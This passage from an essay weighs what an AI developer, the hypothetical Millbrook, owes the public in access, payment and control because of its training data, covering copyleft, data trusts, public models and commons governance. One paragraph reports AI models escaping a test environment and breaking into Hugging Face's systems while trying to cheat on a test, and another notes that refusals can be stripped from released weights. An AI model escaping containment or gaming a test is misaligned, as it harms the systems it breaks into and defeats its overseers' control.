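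Millbrook could also return a cleaned version of the text it collected. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that this would be useful even though the original pages are still online, because somebody has to clean, document and host a dataset. Copyright would stop Millbrook from republishing everything, since a right to train on a page isn't a right to distribute it. It could publish the public-domain and openly licensed text, and for the rest a list of web addresses and its filtering software. The main drawback for Millbrook is that its rivals would be saved the work of cleaning the text themselves. Fair play supports returning cleaned text to projects such as Wikipedia, and Leo XIV's paragraph on data supports a shared archive.

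Open weights would benefit the public most. A Swahili teachers' association could adapt the model, keep its pupils' essays private and continue using it if Millbrook stopped supporting it. Millbrook would lose much of its income, because other companies could sell access to the same model. Releasing only an older model would reduce that loss, but an older model would also be less useful to the public. If other developers' open-weight models catch up within about three months, a model Millbrook releases after a year would add little for most people.

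Furendal suggests using prizes to pay for openness. The government rewards a company for a particular innovation, so the company recovers its investment and everyone can use the model for free. If publishing its newest model would cost Millbrook $5 billion in lost profit, a $5 billion prize would leave the company no worse off. But this amounts to buying the model, which the government wouldn't need to do if Millbrook already owed it to the public.

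### A licence that follows the code

Copyleft, the condition in the GNU licence that adapted code must stay open on the same terms, comes closest to requiring open weights. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that would extend this condition from code to the models trained on it. Developers would have to make the model's architecture and training data freely available, according to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. Shanklin and colleagues expect the licence to discourage "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open but holds back what others need to study or rebuild it.

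A royalty would not address the complaint of a programmer who chose copyleft, because she waived payment. Her claim also depends entirely on where the code came from, since Millbrook would owe her nothing if it had written all its own code.

Her licence binds Millbrook only where the law requires Millbrook to have one. Creative Commons' *CC signals* explains that licences grant permission where copyright applies, and that in many countries copyright doesn't cover many AI uses. The DropTimes reports that contextual copyleft would work under current American law only if training on protected code is not fair use.

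The European Union's exception for text and data mining causes a similar problem. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, conclude that if the exception prevails over licence terms, developers may train on copyleft works without accepting the copyleft condition. They suggest that owners could reserve their rights and offer a new licence that permits training if the developer shares the trained model on the same terms. Owners could extend the condition to the model's output through contracts with everyone who uses it. That seems excessive, because a shopkeeper who asked the model to write a sign would have to let everyone reuse the sign on copyleft terms.

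*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no agreement on whether a software licence can govern weights, since weights are not source code. Ordinary copyleft conditions generally apply when someone shares the adapted work, but Millbrook shares only answers. To cover Millbrook, a licence would have to treat selling access as sharing, as the GNU Affero licence does for modified software that people use over a network.

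Even then, Millbrook could leave such code out of its training files. If it used the code anyway and broke the terms, a court would more likely award damages or order it to stop than make it publish the weights. That seems fair, because a programmer who wrote a thousand lines shouldn't decide whether to release a model that also depends on millions of other people's work. Contextual copyleft helps programmers bargain over new code, but it doesn't give the public a general right to open weights.

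### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, a public body whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf and bargain with developers before training starts. The trust would copy the web, collect human ratings of models' answers, and license both to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Its inspectors would check that licensed developers used only the trust's data.

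The trustees could attach conditions to the licence, such as regular audits or limits on how fast customers can generate text. Some of the royalties would go to people whose work the models displace. A royalty on an image generator, for example, could pay for grants to artists, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs supports musicians.

A trust that held everyone's work would have the bargaining power that a single writer lacks. But Millbrook can already copy the web, so the trust would need either a law against such copying or an offer that developers prefer. A ban would hurt a start-up more than Millbrook, which already has its copy. The trust would also be closing off public text in order to protect it, and developers who train on generated text would have less need for the trust's data.

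Much of the case for the trust does not depend on where the training text came from. Chan and colleagues want the trust partly to deal with unemployment, and they acknowledge that a model could put people out of work even if its developer had trained it only on text from hired workers.

### Danger as a limit

Even someone who owns a thing outright can't always demand it back. Aquinas says that a person holding another's goods for safekeeping should normally return them, but not if the owner wants them to fight against his own country. People who helped write Millbrook's training text have a weaker claim to its weights than that owner has to his goods. If publishing the weights would help someone make a pandemic virus, Millbrook has no duty to publish them, whatever it trained on.

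Dangerous and harmless abilities often depend on the same weights. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix it can also help someone break in. If Millbrook runs the model on its own computers, it can refuse suspicious requests. Once people have downloaded the weights, they may be able to remove the model's refusals, sometimes very easily, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after releasing the weights may have no way to withdraw the model. As a compromise, Millbrook could publish a version that lacks the dangerous abilities.

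If release is too dangerous, Millbrook still owes whatever it can safely provide, just as a farmer who keeps a bull in a field that people have a right to cross ought to give them another way round. Whether payment or supervised access can replace release depends on the reason for the duty. If the duty is one of common use, supervised access fully meets it, because the clinic needs answers. Payment satisfies left-libertarians, who asked for money. Neither payment nor supervised access fully satisfies the copyleft programmer, who wanted people to be free to study and change the program. Danger can override her claim, but Millbrook should then leave her code out of its next model.

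Supervised access can also fail the people it is supposed to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so it ran open models on its own computers. If Millbrook offers supervised access instead of weights, it needs a quick way to admit people it has confirmed are defending their systems.

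### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

That same month, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral urged American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. They argued that open weights widen access, increase competition and let organisations keep control of their data, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Google and OpenAI joined them within days, but Anthropic did not.

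Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called such models "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities, but doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might let someone prepare a virus as a weapon quickly, while defences would take years. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

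Neither side based its case on where the training text came from. Nvidia and the other signatories wanted companies to be free to publish weights, which is different from saying that companies owe them to anyone.

Their positions partly follow their business interests. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, who warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they also depend on closed models, so business interests don't fully explain the companies' positions. A company with a commercial motive can also be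 right about the danger.

A company's claim that a model is too dangerous to publish is better judged by what the company does than by its motives. If Millbrook makes that claim but sells access to anyone with a credit card, it should be able to say what misuse its supervision prevents. Danger can justify keeping the newest weights secret, but it can't justify hiding which books Millbrook trained on or charging a poor clinic the full price. Once another developer has published an equally capable model, Millbrook can't protect the public by keeping its own weights secret.

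Outsiders should also be able to check a developer's reason for withholding a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments share no standard for when to release advanced models openly, and proposes tiers of release based on rigorous risk assessment. Amodei's proposal would provide such a check, and would apply to Anthropic's own models too. But he also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic's sales and, in his view, national security. If independent testers found Millbrook's model safe to publish, Millbrook might still have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but it could no longer cite danger.

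### Benefiting and deciding

A child may receive the income from money her grandmother left in trust while the trustees choose the investments, so she has a right to benefit without a right to decide. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction about AI, and point out that free use can work against collective decisions. If Millbrook publishes its weights, everyone can use the model, but it will be much harder for a parliament to forbid some uses later.

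The argument from common data, as Furendal reads it, supports only a right to benefit, so he gives separate arguments for collective ownership.

One is that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. He quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing businesses. That could mean state-run AI companies or seats for civil society groups on company boards. But Dahl's argument covers every business, so it would apply equally to a carmaker, or to Millbrook if it had bought all its training text.

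Furendal's other argument is about the power companies have over governments. A government may hesitate to tax or regulate a company that could move its jobs and investment elsewhere, and the company can lobby for weaker rules. Sharing the profits leaves that power in place, so Furendal thinks the ownership of the companies should change. The origin of the data is secondary in this argument. People often resent taxes as confiscation, and he thinks they would more readily accept dividends for citizens whose common inheritance helped to build the companies.

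Owning shares doesn't guarantee a say either. Some technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, and Furendal mentions Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta as the most extreme example. Suppose Millbrook has a billion shares. The public owns half, and the founders own 100 million that carry ten votes each instead of one. The public then has 500 million of the 1.9 billion votes, or about 26%, and the founders have a majority.

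### Public shares or public models

Public ownership of AI companies could change the government more than it changes the companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's goals but expect a government that owns AI shares to have the same interests as other shareholders. It would have a reason to relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it is unsuitable. They compare this with Norway, where they say the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They also mention American public pension funds, whose duty to earn money outweighs any wish to steer companies towards the public interest.

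Suppose a new safety rule would lower Millbrook's share price by a tenth. A fund that held half the shares, worth $500 billion, would lose $50 billion as soon as investors heard about the rule. Under the senator's bill, the fund's commissioners would vote for public safety, but they would also have to protect the fund's solvency.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate payment from control. They favour taxes for payment, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use or a tax on the tokens that models process. They also propose an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Private companies would still operate but would have to match the public model to win customers.

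Taxes can also make a government dependent on an industry. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, so its financial interest in oil goes beyond its shareholdings. Revenue from a token tax would likewise rise with AI use. But it wouldn't fall merely because investors expected lower profits, so the government would have less reason to protect a company's share price. Revenue from an energy tax would fall if developers used less electricity, but the government might welcome the lower use.

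Nathan Sanders and Schneier give Switzerland's Apertus as an example of a public model. Public employees and university researchers built it with appropriately licensed training data, on an existing public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. It doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but Sanders and Schneier rate it far above them for transparency and respect for copyright.

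A public model would give citizens some influence without taking anything from Millbrook. If Kenya built one, its parliament could require it to handle coastal Swahili well and could set a fixed price for schools. That would meet a public need, but it wouldn't fulfill any obligation Millbrook had unless Millbrook helped pay for it. A weak public model would also put little pressure on Millbrook, since most people would keep using the better one. Public models are probably most useful for languages and services that companies neglect.

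### Governing AI as a commons

Communities can also govern AI resources themselves, instead of leaving decisions to a company or the state. Garrido-Merchán calls this *commons-governed AI* and defines it as an arrangement in which a defined community shares a resource and makes its own rules about access, contributions and benefits. The idea builds on Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the ones that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that members could change, monitoring, and penalties in proportion to the offence.

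Garrido-Merchán applies this to data, computing power, models, energy, and the shared tools and tests that developers rely on. A group of hospitals, for example, can train a model together without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which averages them. In a data cooperative, which works like a credit union, members pool their data, vote on how to use it and share what it earns. Public supercomputers fit the definition less well, because officials usually decide who may use them.

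Open weights alone don't make a model a commons either. If Millbrook published its weights, it would still choose the data for the next model and remain one of the few companies that could afford to train it. BLOOM, an open-weight model, comes closer because an open scientific collaboration built it on a public supercomputer in France.

Garrido-Merchán argues that arrangements last when they combine several resources, such as a data cooperative that also has computing power. This is plausible, since a cooperative with no computers has to take its data to a company that has them. But the evidence is mainly the author's own ratings of these arrangements, and most of the arrangements are only a few years old, while some of the systems Ostrom studied had lasted for centuries.

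Like joint ownership, this kind of governance works for a village or for Wikipedia's editors, but not for everyone who has written a web page. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Garrido-Merchán describes, a people decides collectively how others may use data about it, and may restrict access. For groups like these, the origin of the material supports a right to make decisions about their own material, but not about how Millbrook runs its business.

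### What the four traditions require

The table shows what each tradition would require of Millbrook, either because of its training text or because of its general duties as an owner. Any requirement listed under access can be limited if meeting it would be dangerous.

| Tradition | Access | Payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Answers for people in desperate need, and continued service for people who depend on the model and have lost the old way of managing | Compensation for people left worse off, on Nozick's reading | None |
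| Aquinas and Catholic teaching | Free or at cost for people who need the model and can't pay more | Surplus for people in need, in money or in kind | Outside checks, a route of appeal and a part in managing shared data |
| Left-libertarianism | No right to the model | An equal share of the rent, which is about half a cent each for Millbrook's early copy of the web | None |
| Copyright, unjust enrichment and fair play | Open weights only if a valid copyleft condition covers the model | Payment to authors with legal claims, and help with the upkeep of projects such as Wikipedia | Owners may refuse some uses of their work but have no say in the company |
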